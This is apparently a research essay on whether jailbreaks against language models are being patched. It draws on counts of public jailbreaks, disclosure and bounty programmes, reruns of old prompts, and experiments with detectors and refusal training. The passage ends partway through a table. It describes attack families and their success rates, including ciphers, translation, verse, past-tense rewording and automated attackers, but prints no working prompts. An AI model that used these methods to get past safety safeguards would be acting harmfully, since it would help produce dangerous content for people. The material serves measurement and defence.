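A software flaw is in a particular place in the code, where a programmer can inspect the repair. FreeType, a program that draws fonts, once reserved too little memory for images embedded in a font file. In 2014 its developers added a check that rejected oversized images, but the check ran after the program had cut the image's recorded width and height to smaller numbers. Attackers exploited this in 2020, and the developers moved the check before that step. Stone could explain from the few lines involved why checking earlier in 2014 would have prevented both attacks, whatever font file an attacker used.

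A jailbreak usually can't be traced to one place that a programmer can fix. A language model's response depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can identify the few that make it comply with a harmful request framed as fiction. After retraining the model, a developer can test many prompts but can't tell from the changed numbers whether all similar prompts will fail. The main exceptions are faults in the ordinary software around the model. If a filter never receives the text in uploaded images, for example, a programmer can find the missing step and add it.

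The FreeType check also has almost no effect on ordinary users, because a normal font doesn't contain an image that large. A patch that stops a whole family of jailbreaks is likely to cause more false positives, so AI developers have a reason to patch narrowly that font software developers seldom have.

Ozment and Schechter could follow a fixed set of flaws for years because most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same. It took two and a half years for half of OpenBSD's reported old flaws to surface. A developer may replace a language model much sooner than that, and the new model can lose both old flaws and old repairs. The closest equivalent to an old flaw in OpenBSD is an attack family that works on one model after another because the developer trains them all in a similar way. Measuring depletion would require tracking such families across model versions.

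Project Zero's question about variants is easier to apply to jailbreaks. Whoever keeps a list of public jailbreaks could mark each new one that exploits an already patched weakness. If most new jailbreaks are variants, the patches are probably too narrow, even if the total is falling. Marking them would take judgement, as it does in software, where Ozment and Schechter found it hardest to decide whether a group of related reports described one vulnerability or several.

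Developers of AI models do have one advantage, which is speed. Rescorla doubted the value of publishing vulnerabilities partly because users were slow to install patches. In his model, publishing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*_private + *C*_public) > *C*_public,

where *p* is the probability that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, *C*_private is the damage they would do before anyone else knew of it, and *C*_public is the damage after it becomes public. If the two costs are equal, *p* must be above 50%. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can patch it for all users at once. If this cuts *C*_public to a tenth of *C*_private, *p* need only be above 9%. The calculation assumes that the patch works on variants too, and it doesn't help with models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't make them install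 anything.

Rescorla adds that finding flaws might be worthwhile if the developer can fix them without revealing them. That is hard with open-source software, where anyone can read the change, but easy with a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers.

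## How many jailbreaks are reported in public, and why the number changes

Rescorla could count software vulnerabilities in one public index. Jailbreaks appear in forums, chat servers, prompt-sharing websites, research papers and developers' inboxes, so anyone counting them has to choose where to look. One long public series does fall, but it records how often people on a single forum discuss jailbreaks, and they can lose interest for reasons unrelated to patches.

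### Counts from 2023

To assemble their 1,405 jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues searched 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They found 15,140 prompts of all kinds and classed 9.3% as jailbreaks, mostly relying on the tags that users had added. Adding up their figures by platform gives:

| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
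| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Open datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |

Until August 2023, at least 62% of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, a chat service whose separate servers people join by invitation. From September, about three quarters or more came from websites, especially FlowGPT. Someone who followed only Reddit and Discord would have missed most of the jailbreaks shared that autumn.

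The number of public reports can also fall because a source stops adding them. Shen and colleagues found 79 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked, but the site added no prompts after May 2023. A count of new jailbreaks based only on that site would have dropped to zero that June, even though new ones kept appearing elsewhere.

The total also depends on what is counted. Shen and colleagues sorted related prompts into 131 groups, so their collection could support a much smaller count than 1,405. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, counted 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, although they drew on JailbreakChat and on Shen and colleagues' collection. To imitate the attacks in circulation, they sampled prompts at random from JailbreakChat for each day, favoring popular ones, so one template can appear on many days.

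Piet and colleagues considered the labels in the earlier collection inaccurate and redid them by hand. Shen and colleagues had asked three people to label a sample of 400 prompts, and the three agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show how often the users' own tags were wrong.

Many of the jailbreaks that circulated in 2023 were probably not very new. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so it still caught most of the later ones. However, the sampling favours old prompts that stayed popular, so the data look more repetitive than a list of only new jailbreaks would.

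### A falling share of posts

Neither collection continues past 2023, so neither covers a long enough period to show a sustained decline. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts by topic from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering December 2022 to November 2025. The share about jailbreak prompts was 3.8% in March 2023 and later fell to 0.4%. At a constant 125 posts a day, the forum's average, that would be a drop from nearly five jailbreak posts a day to one every two days.

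Patches may have contributed to this drop, but other topics declined too. Posts about programming became rarer over the same three years, presumably not because ChatGPT had become worse at it. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%. Dai and colleagues explain the general pattern by saying that people post what feels "worth posting about" and stop mentioning a use once it becomes routine.

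Dai and colleagues also suggest that discussion of particular uses may have moved to specialised forums. One such forum for jailbreakers, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and more than 229,000 by December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Its membership grew 17-fold while the share of jailbreak posts on the main forum was shrinking. Membership is a poor measure of activity, since people who lose interest seldom leave, but the increase makes it hard to conclude from the main forum's decline that jailbreak discussion fell overall. The data also exclude posts that moderators removed or users deleted, so stricter moderation would lower the share as well.

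The evidence that fewer new jailbreaks are becoming public is therefore weak. A declining share of posts on one forum fits all three explanations for fewer reports, and it may not mean that the number of new jailbreaks fell.

Conversation logs avoid part of this problem because they include attempts that nobody posts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on many measures of complexity. The attempts were not significantly more complex, and this held over time. The study also found that assistants were becoming safer, and concluded that safeguards were improving while users' sophistication stayed the same. This gives some support to the view that models have become harder to misuse, at least for ordinary users. The complexity result alone would be weak evidence, because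 users have no reason to write more elaborate attacks if simple ones still work.

### Who searches, and what counts as a report

A few persistent people can noticeably change the total. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and worked on an average of nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection. If a developer had hired the people behind those 28 accounts and required them to keep their findings private, the public count could have dropped by nearly a fifth without any change to a model.

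*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions work by one of the two researchers that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A tally could record this work as hundreds of jailbreaks, a handful of techniques or a single paper.

Automation can inflate a count further. GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code, restructured its bounty for security flaws after a flood of AI-generated reports, and now runs a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A flood of reports can raise the public count, and moving reports to a private scheme can lower it, without any change in how secure the software is.

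Reports are also likely to bunch around launches, because a new model attracts attention from journalists and jailbreakers. Bounties can have a similar effect, because some run for only a month or two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and on a wider range of harms.

A programme's rules determine which discoveries it records. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and problems that are already widely known, according to Help Net Security. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that when an attack hijacks an AI agent, the behaviour must recur in at least half of all tries. These rules are sensible for deciding whom to pay, but a hijack that works one time in ten would not be counted.

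Many developers have no suitable programme. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which are among the largest developers, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they get no acknowledgement and have no room to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

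Legal risk may discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks and developers from responding. Searching for harmful outputs usually violates a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection that many companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers may worry that a record of known risks could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered, but they don't show that it explains any particular case.

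### Closed forums and stricter terms

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025. According to PiunikaWeb, the community received no warning. The notice on the page cited only a violation of Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. The data from Dai and colleagues end in November 2025, so the ban can't explain the drop they found, but it interrupts any later data series that relied on the forum.

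PiunikaWeb also reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers, where they are harder for outsiders to follow. Even before the ban, *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across online communities, first recorded 42.9% of them on Discord. A count limited to public web pages would therefore miss many jailbreaks or register them late, and would probably miss more after the ban.

X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms at about the same time. From 15 January 2026, the new terms count attempts to get around the platform's controls as misuse, including jailbreaking and prompt injection. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* found no such wording in the 2024 terms. X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

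The clause most obviously concerns people who attack X's own AI features, such as the chatbot Grok. It is less clear whether X would use it against someone who posts a jailbreak for another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that many people still publish their jailbreak findings on X. The clause may have made some users more cautious, but nobody can count the posts they decided not to write.

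Some jailbreakers announce a discovery without publishing it. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have found a universal jailbreak and withheld it. Outsiders have no evidence of this beyond his statement. His claim would be included in a count of announcements but not in a count of published prompts.

### The case for reporting in private

Withholding a working jailbreak from the public gives the model's developer time to reproduce it and prepare a patch before others can copy the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. Even a few days of publication could be dangerous for a jailbreak that unlocks help with chemical weapons, but there is much less reason to withhold one that makes a chatbot swear.

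Government testers also report privately. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The team shares such results with the companies so they can fix the problem. Because the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, readers can't add the jailbreak to any model's record or check whether the company patched it.

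In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) broadly supported bounties and other disclosure programmes. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far ordinary software security practices could help with AI safeguards. It argues that such programmes could keep safeguards effective after a model's release and draw more security researchers into the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But sorting the reports can take a lot of effort, and a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. The post also says that developers first need mature security management, or they may mishandle the reports they receive, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

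Two of the post's recommendations would also affect the number of reports. One is that developers look for weaknesses themselves and deal with them before opening a programme, which would remove many of the easy ones before the public could find them. The other is that developers make reports easy to track, for example with unique identifiers, which would help anyone trying to remove duplicates. AISI and NCSC left open how public the programmes should be.

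The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological, chemical and similar weapons are not public, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks "(even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally waited a few months for the company to fix a flaw, then published. These agreements set no end date, so outsiders learn neither how many jailbreaks participants found nor how long the fixes took. Participants may also be barred from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open and requires no such agreement.

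Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper submits jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But they quote the companies' own terms, and their proposal would keep the dangerous details secret. An independent body would collect reports, notify every affected developer and give them time to respond. It would then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Software has had a coordinator of this kind since 1988. Keeping prompts secret while they still work protects the public, and publishing how many there are would do little to weaken that protection.

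### Fewer reports at the same rate of success

If each successful search yields one jailbreak, the number of public reports is

hours of search × successes per hour × share published.

Suppose that in one year people spend 10,000 hours looking for jailbreaks, find one every 50 hours and publish 60% of them. Only the second figure, the rate at which people find jailbreaks, describes how hard the models are to break. The table compares that year with three possible versions of the following year.

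| | First year | Less searching and publishing | Harder models | Harder models, busy launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of search | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours per success | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreaks found | 200 | 150 | 100 | 400 |
| Share published | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Public reports | 120 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

Public reports can halve even when the models are as easy to break as before. For example, if people find 200 jailbreaks and publish 60% of them, there are 120 reports. If they then search a quarter less and publish only 40% of their finds, they find 150 and publish 60, while the number of unpublished jailbreaks rises from 80 to 90. Reports would also halve if each jailbreak took twice as long to find and nothing else changed.

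In the last column, the models have become twice as hard to break, but a popular launch quadruples the hours people spend looking for jailbreaks, so reports double. Concluding that the safeguards got worse would be the opposite mistake. A developer could improve its safeguards and still get more bad publicity than the year before.

### What to divide by

The most useful rate would be reports per hour of search by people of similar skill. Hobbyists don't record their hours, so in practice this means using the recorded hours of paid testers or bounty participants. Dividing by the number of users would be easy but misleading. ChatGPT has close to a billion users, most of whom presumably never look for a jailbreak, so a growing user base would lower the rate even if nothing else changed.

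Counting attempts is more practical. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. That rate is far more informative than the 62,000 alone. However, attempts now take little effort. To get the anthrax instructions, the AISI team used an algorithm that sent the chatbot thousands of questions and prompts. If testers move from handwritten prompts to automated ones, successes per attempt can fall while successes per hour rise. A series would need to record both rates, along with the testers' tools and computing power.

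It would also need the number of private reports, which only developers or a central body could supply, and the dates when programmes opened, closed or changed their rules. Each entry should give the model version, severity and attack family.

Even then, changes in the most serious category would be hard to interpret. A drop from six published universal jailbreaks in one year to three in the next could be due to chance. If discoveries arrive independently at a steady average of six a year, about 15% of years will have three or fewer.

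## Old jailbreak prompts tested again on newer models

Rerunning an old jailbreak on a newer model avoids much of the trouble with counting reports, because the result doesn't depend on how many people are looking for jailbreaks or what they publish. The tester sends the same text to both versions and compares the answers. The most detailed comparisons used ChatGPT models from 2023 and early 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. The effectiveness of hand-written prompts fell sharply within a year, while that of attacks that generated new prompts for each model declined much less.

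### Public prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

In 2023 OpenAI offered programmers three dated versions of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues tested all three with 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups in their collection and a random sample of 129 from the rest. They combined the prompts with questions on 13 forbidden subjects, from malware to legal advice. The table gives the average success rates.

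| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions asked directly | 55 prompts from the largest groups | 129 other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Little changed between March and June. On the November version, 71% of the 55 prompts had a success rate below 10%, and the best of them had dropped from nearly 100% to 48%. But three of the 129 less popular prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. A tester who reran only the best-known prompts would have missed them.

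The rate for direct questions is high because GPT-3.5 usually answered some of the forbidden ones, such as those about political campaigning or financial advice. That rate hardly changed, so the model had not become more cautious about the questions themselves. By November, it was about a quarter as likely to answer a question placed inside an old jailbreak as one asked directly.

### The test with harmless questions

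Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as "what is the result of 1 + 1", into the disabled prompts. The November version refused these too, so the surrounding text must have triggered the refusals. This suggests that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it.

But the safeguard may have recognised more than the wording of known prompts. Jailbreak templates often tell the model to ignore its rules, and some order it to swear in every sentence. A model that had learned to refuse all such instructions would also refuse to add 1 and 1 when a template surrounded the question. That would fix a whole family of attacks, which is much better than only blocking old prompts.

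When Shen and colleagues altered the disabled prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of change. This is well below the 69% the originals had reached in March, so the safeguard probably covered more than the exact texts, but it clearly left part of the weakness open. It took between seven and ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's new, lower rate, which is little work for a program.

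### Old prompts compared with new ones

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested prompts from the same collection on the same three versions, along with an automated attack that writes new prompts for each question. The hand-written prompts got answers to 77.2% of the questions on the March version, 66.1% on the June version and 51.3% on the November version. The automated attack got answers to more than 80% on all three.

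Takemoto's 51% for the November version is far above the 10% in the table because Takemoto tried 24 prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked, while Shen and colleagues averaged over all prompts. An attacker needs only one working prompt, so Takemoto's measure is closer to an attacker's real chances.

The gap between old and new prompts was wider on 50 harmful requests from another test set. On the November version of GPT-3.5, the old hand-written prompts succeeded on 8% of them and the new ones on 80%. On GPT-4 the figures were 2% and 88%. A tester who reran only the old prompts would have concluded that GPT-4 was nearly immune, even though the automated attack needed an average of only about five tries for each success. This fits explanation (b), that developers had blocked the known templates without fixing the underlying weaknesses. Rewording can also turn a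 request into a milder one, which the model then answers. Takemoto's grader compared each answer with the original request, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

Old prompts can also fail on a newer model that nobody has patched against them. People published them because they worked on a model available at the time, and another model may respond differently to the same text. Takemoto found that hand-written jailbreak prompts did worse than direct questions on both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, and thinks this is because many of them were written for GPT-3.5. If old prompts succeed less often on a newer model, part of the drop may therefore be because nobody has adapted them to it yet.

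### Tests every two weeks

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study now known as JailbreakRadar, repeated its tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI changed the version that programs received when they requested GPT-3.5 without giving a date, from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024.

After the switch, hand-written templates largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise the question, for example by encoding it. The success rates of three automated attacks, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, changed fairly little. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts based on the model's answers. GPTFuzz makes random changes to hand-written templates, so its results suggest that variants still worked after the originals had failed.

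Chu and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 throughout, and only two attacks on it weakened, both slightly. They used the same kinds of attack and the same grading on GPT-3.5, so the drop there most likely came from that model's new version. GPT-4's steady results are not evidence about patching, because OpenAI had not replaced the version being tested.

The date of the switch also matters, because a patch can exist for months without reaching every user. Most of the old prompts that the November version refused still worked on the June version, and programs that relied on the default kept getting the June version until February.

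Chu and colleagues also tested three generations of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. These tests show how differently attacks can age:

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (question asked directly) | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Hand-written templates (average of three) | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into a less common language | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
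| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Most successful automated attack | 88% | 88% | 55% |

The hand-written templates stopped working almost entirely. By Llama 3.1, PAIR and TAP did little better than direct questions, so their apparently steady results are weak evidence that an attacker still had an advantage. The most successful attack became a third less effective between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Rerunning the templates could not have revealed this drop because they were already failing.

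Translation, by contrast, worked better on more capable models, although it was still less effective than asking directly. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater ability, since a model has to understand a disguised question before it can answer it. A more capable model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that failed on its predecessor, even if every old patch still works.

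### Retests in 2026

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Its grader counts an answer as a success only if it gives concrete and complete content that fits the original request. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. This supports explanation (a), that attacks have become harder to find, better than the failure of a fixed prompt would, because a method can produce different prompts for different models. However, developers could have read about all 11 methods. *JailMeter* also found that larger models can be more vulnerable to sophisticated prompts because they are better at carrying them out.

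Rerunning a jailbreak can also show that it still works. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, describes a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network. It still worked weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Blocking it could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. An old jailbreak may therefore still work because the developer wants to avoid false positives rather than because a patch failed.

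### Requests rewritten as poetry

In late 2025 Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, researchers in Italy, tested whether models that refuse plainly worded requests also refuse them in verse. Their paper, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, covers 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 poems that each contained a harmful request, and on average 62% got an unsafe answer. To check that the result didn't depend on their own writing, they also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse. The prose originals succeeded 8% of the time and the verse versions 43%.

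The averages combine very different results. All 20 handmade poems worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The converted poems worked 5% of the time on Anthropic's models, 9% on OpenAI's, 66% on Google's and 72% on DeepSeek's. The paper's text says the handmade poems worked 45% to 55% of the time on Claude, but its table lists 10%, 35% and 45% for the three Claude models. With only 20 poems, a single answer changes a model's rate by five points.

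Three language models graded every answer by majority vote, and people reviewed unclear cases. All three graders were also among the 25 models tested, so they graded some of their own answers. As a check, five people labelled 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the automated grades. Those 600 are about 1% of the roughly 60,000 answers, although Bisconti and colleagues describe a 5% sample in the paper's introduction. Willing engagement with a harmful request counted as unsafe, so some successful attacks may have produced nothing an attacker could use. Bisconti and colleagues consider their success rates a lower bound because they graded conservatively, but they acknowledge that language models tend to label too many answers unsafe.

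The same group tested 31 models in a follow-up, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, took requests from the same safety test and rewrote them in five other literary and scholarly styles. The direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. (The Spokesman-Review credits poetry with fooling 31 systems, but that is the number in the follow-up, which didn't use poems.)

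Neither study reran old prompts, but five models appear in both, which makes it possible to compare poetry with the newer styles:

| Model | Prose requests | Converted poems | Five other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

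The converted poems almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the other styles worked a quarter of the time. If Anthropic had rerun only the poems, it would have seen a nearly perfect result and learned nothing about the other styles. Rerunning old prompts also can't show how much effort the next attack will take.

The comparison is rough because the follow-up hid the harmful request inside an analytical task, used three graders, two of them different, and told all three to mark an answer unsafe when uncertain. That instruction can't easily explain the whole gap, since the graders found few unsafe answers to direct requests. But a model that interprets a strange text without quite refusing is more likely to leave a grader uncertain.

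Success rates also varied by subject. Galisai and colleagues recorded no successes against Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 on prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the rates across all subjects were 16% and 9% respectively. The weapons prompts worked 61% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Updates, chance and graders

A tester can download Llama 3 and run the same model years later, but a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers without changing the version name. Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations in their results under the same version name and suspect that OpenAI was still making minor changes. The fluctuations could also be due to chance, but if the model did change, two tests under one version name may compare different safeguards.

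When a tester reruns a prompt only once, the result can depend heavily on chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score, but for nearly one in five, some answers scored 0 and others scored 1.

Grading can also introduce errors. The automated grader that Chu and colleagues used agreed with people on 94.84% of 640 answers and disagreed on 33. The grader was GPT-4, so an unannounced change to GPT-4 could have shifted the results for GPT-3.5 even if GPT-3.5 had not changed.

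*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders, including those from JailbreakRadar and *JailMeter*, with human labels. Another of the six, JADES, did best overall, and the choice of grader had an important effect on measured success. The GPT-3.5 studies contain a likely example. Takemoto asked the November version each forbidden question directly up to 25 times and got at least one success on 34.4% of them. Shen and colleagues reported an average success rate of 41.6% for the same questions and version. Extra tries can't lower the chance of at least one success, so differences in grading or settings probably explain the gap. The gap is about as large as some of the changes that reruns are supposed to detect. Testers can remove grading differences by saving the old model's answers and rescoring them with the grader they use for the new model.

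## Experiments on whether a fix covers more than the reported attack

When most of the old jailbreak prompts stopped working on ChatGPT in late 2023, outsiders had to guess from its refusals what OpenAI had changed. In an experiment, researchers make the patch themselves, so they know which attacks it was built from and can test it on others they held back. The result depends heavily on how different the two sets of attacks are. A filter trained to recognise one cipher may well catch another, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a request written as a poem.

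### Filters that learn from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues used six known kinds of jailbreak. One hides the forbidden request in a cipher, another fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying, and a third leads up to the request over several messages. The researchers also made a variant of each kind and kept it out of the training data. For instance, the cipher variant used Morse code, and the variant of the second attack included more examples.

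The experiment simulates a developer who learns of an attack and has to react quickly. The researchers gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each kind of jailbreak, along with a language model's imitations of them, and the defence adapted in one of five ways. They then tested the defence against new attacks of the same kinds and, after those, the variants, all with forbidden requests that had not appeared in training.

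| Defence | How it adapts | Effect on variants, compared with known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks, and checks them against harmless prompts | Much weaker |
| Retrained classifier | The classifier trains on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Somewhat weaker, but the best of the five |
| Text similarity | A simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using a numerical summary of each text | Much weaker |
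| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new prompt | Somewhat weaker |
| Added passage | A language model writes a reminder that the system attaches to the user's message | Sometimes stronger |

With one example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of known attacks more than 240-fold and that of variants more than 15-fold, averaged over three models. Text patterns also cut the success rate of known attacks more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on variants than the classifier did.

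A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 15-fold cut in the success rate. If the variants had worked half the time before the patch, someone who made 50 independent tries after it would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one through.

Training on imitations made the classifier much more effective. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting known attacks and variants together. With 1,000 imitations of each kind, about 1.3% did. The imitations helped even though some were flawed, such as one that should have asked for a bomb but asked for a device to warn people of an emergency. With text patterns instead of a classifier, the imitations only about halved the attacks' success rate.

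All five defences made the system refuse more harmless queries. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, and the retrained classifier had the smallest. But the harmless queries in the training data and the test came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adjusted to that collection. The queries had also passed a filter for inappropriate content, so few of them would have looked like an attack. A chemistry student or a crime novelist would probably have harmless queries refused more often than the test suggests.

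### A filter retrained every week

The jailbreaks in circulation change over time, so a filter that works this month may miss some of next month's attacks. Piet and colleagues tested how well regular retraining deals with this. They had no access to a chatbot company's traffic, so they reconstructed a plausible stream of attacks for ten months of 2023.

They started with 76 templates from JailbreakChat and 188 archived copies of the site, which show each template's votes on a given date. They interpolated the votes for the days in between, then simulated ten attacks a day. Each simulated attacker had an even chance of being a novice, who picked templates in proportion to their votes, or an experienced user, who favoured the templates that were gaining votes fastest. This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data. The other 900 are dated posts from the collection by Shen and colleagues.

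The templates, the votes and the 19,650 harmless queries are real, but the 3,000 daily attacks are synthetic. Piet and colleagues filled nearly all the templates with randomly chosen forbidden requests. Each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average. Once a template is in the training data, later attacks that use it are mostly the same text with a different request inserted, which makes the test easy.

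Piet and colleagues compared their fixed detector, trained only on the first month of data, with one retrained every week. At a threshold that blocked 0.1% of harmless queries, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of the jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. The retrained detector did just as well in the last month, when the fixed one did worst. At that threshold, a service that receives 10 million harmless messages a day would still wrongly block 10,000 of them.

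The retraining needed no human labels after the first month. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were all correct. Having people label every prompt worked no better. But the method depends on an accurate first detector, because early mistakes go into the training data for later ones. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while a detector that was never retrained missed 2%.

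The detector did much worse on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks absent from their data: GCG, which adds strings of apparent nonsense to a request, and AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts by trial and error. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. It had missed almost nothing in the ordinary stream, so its results there gave no sign of this weakness.

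A second system did better by checking what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the forbidden request, combines the jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests, and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the small model's answers cover at least five types of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, with a false positive rate of about 1% on harmless queries. Because it acts only after the chatbot has answered, it can alert a developer to a new family of jailbreaks but can't stop the first attack.

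Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Their results therefore show how well a detector keeps up with people who share popular templates, which is much easier than stopping someone who is trying to beat the detector.

### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

Training the model itself might produce a more general fix, because the model could learn to recognise a harmful request however a user words it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a simple rewording that ordinary safety training had failed to cover. When they asked GPT-4o how people had done something harmful in the past, instead of how to do it now, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 88%. They allowed 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests and counted a success if any of the 20 worked.

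They then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5. They made 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and trained the model to refuse them. To keep it from refusing everything, they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data in four different proportions. They tested it on the other 50 requests. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless requests on similar subjects that each model refused.

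| Share of past-tense refusals in the training data | Success rate of past-tense requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
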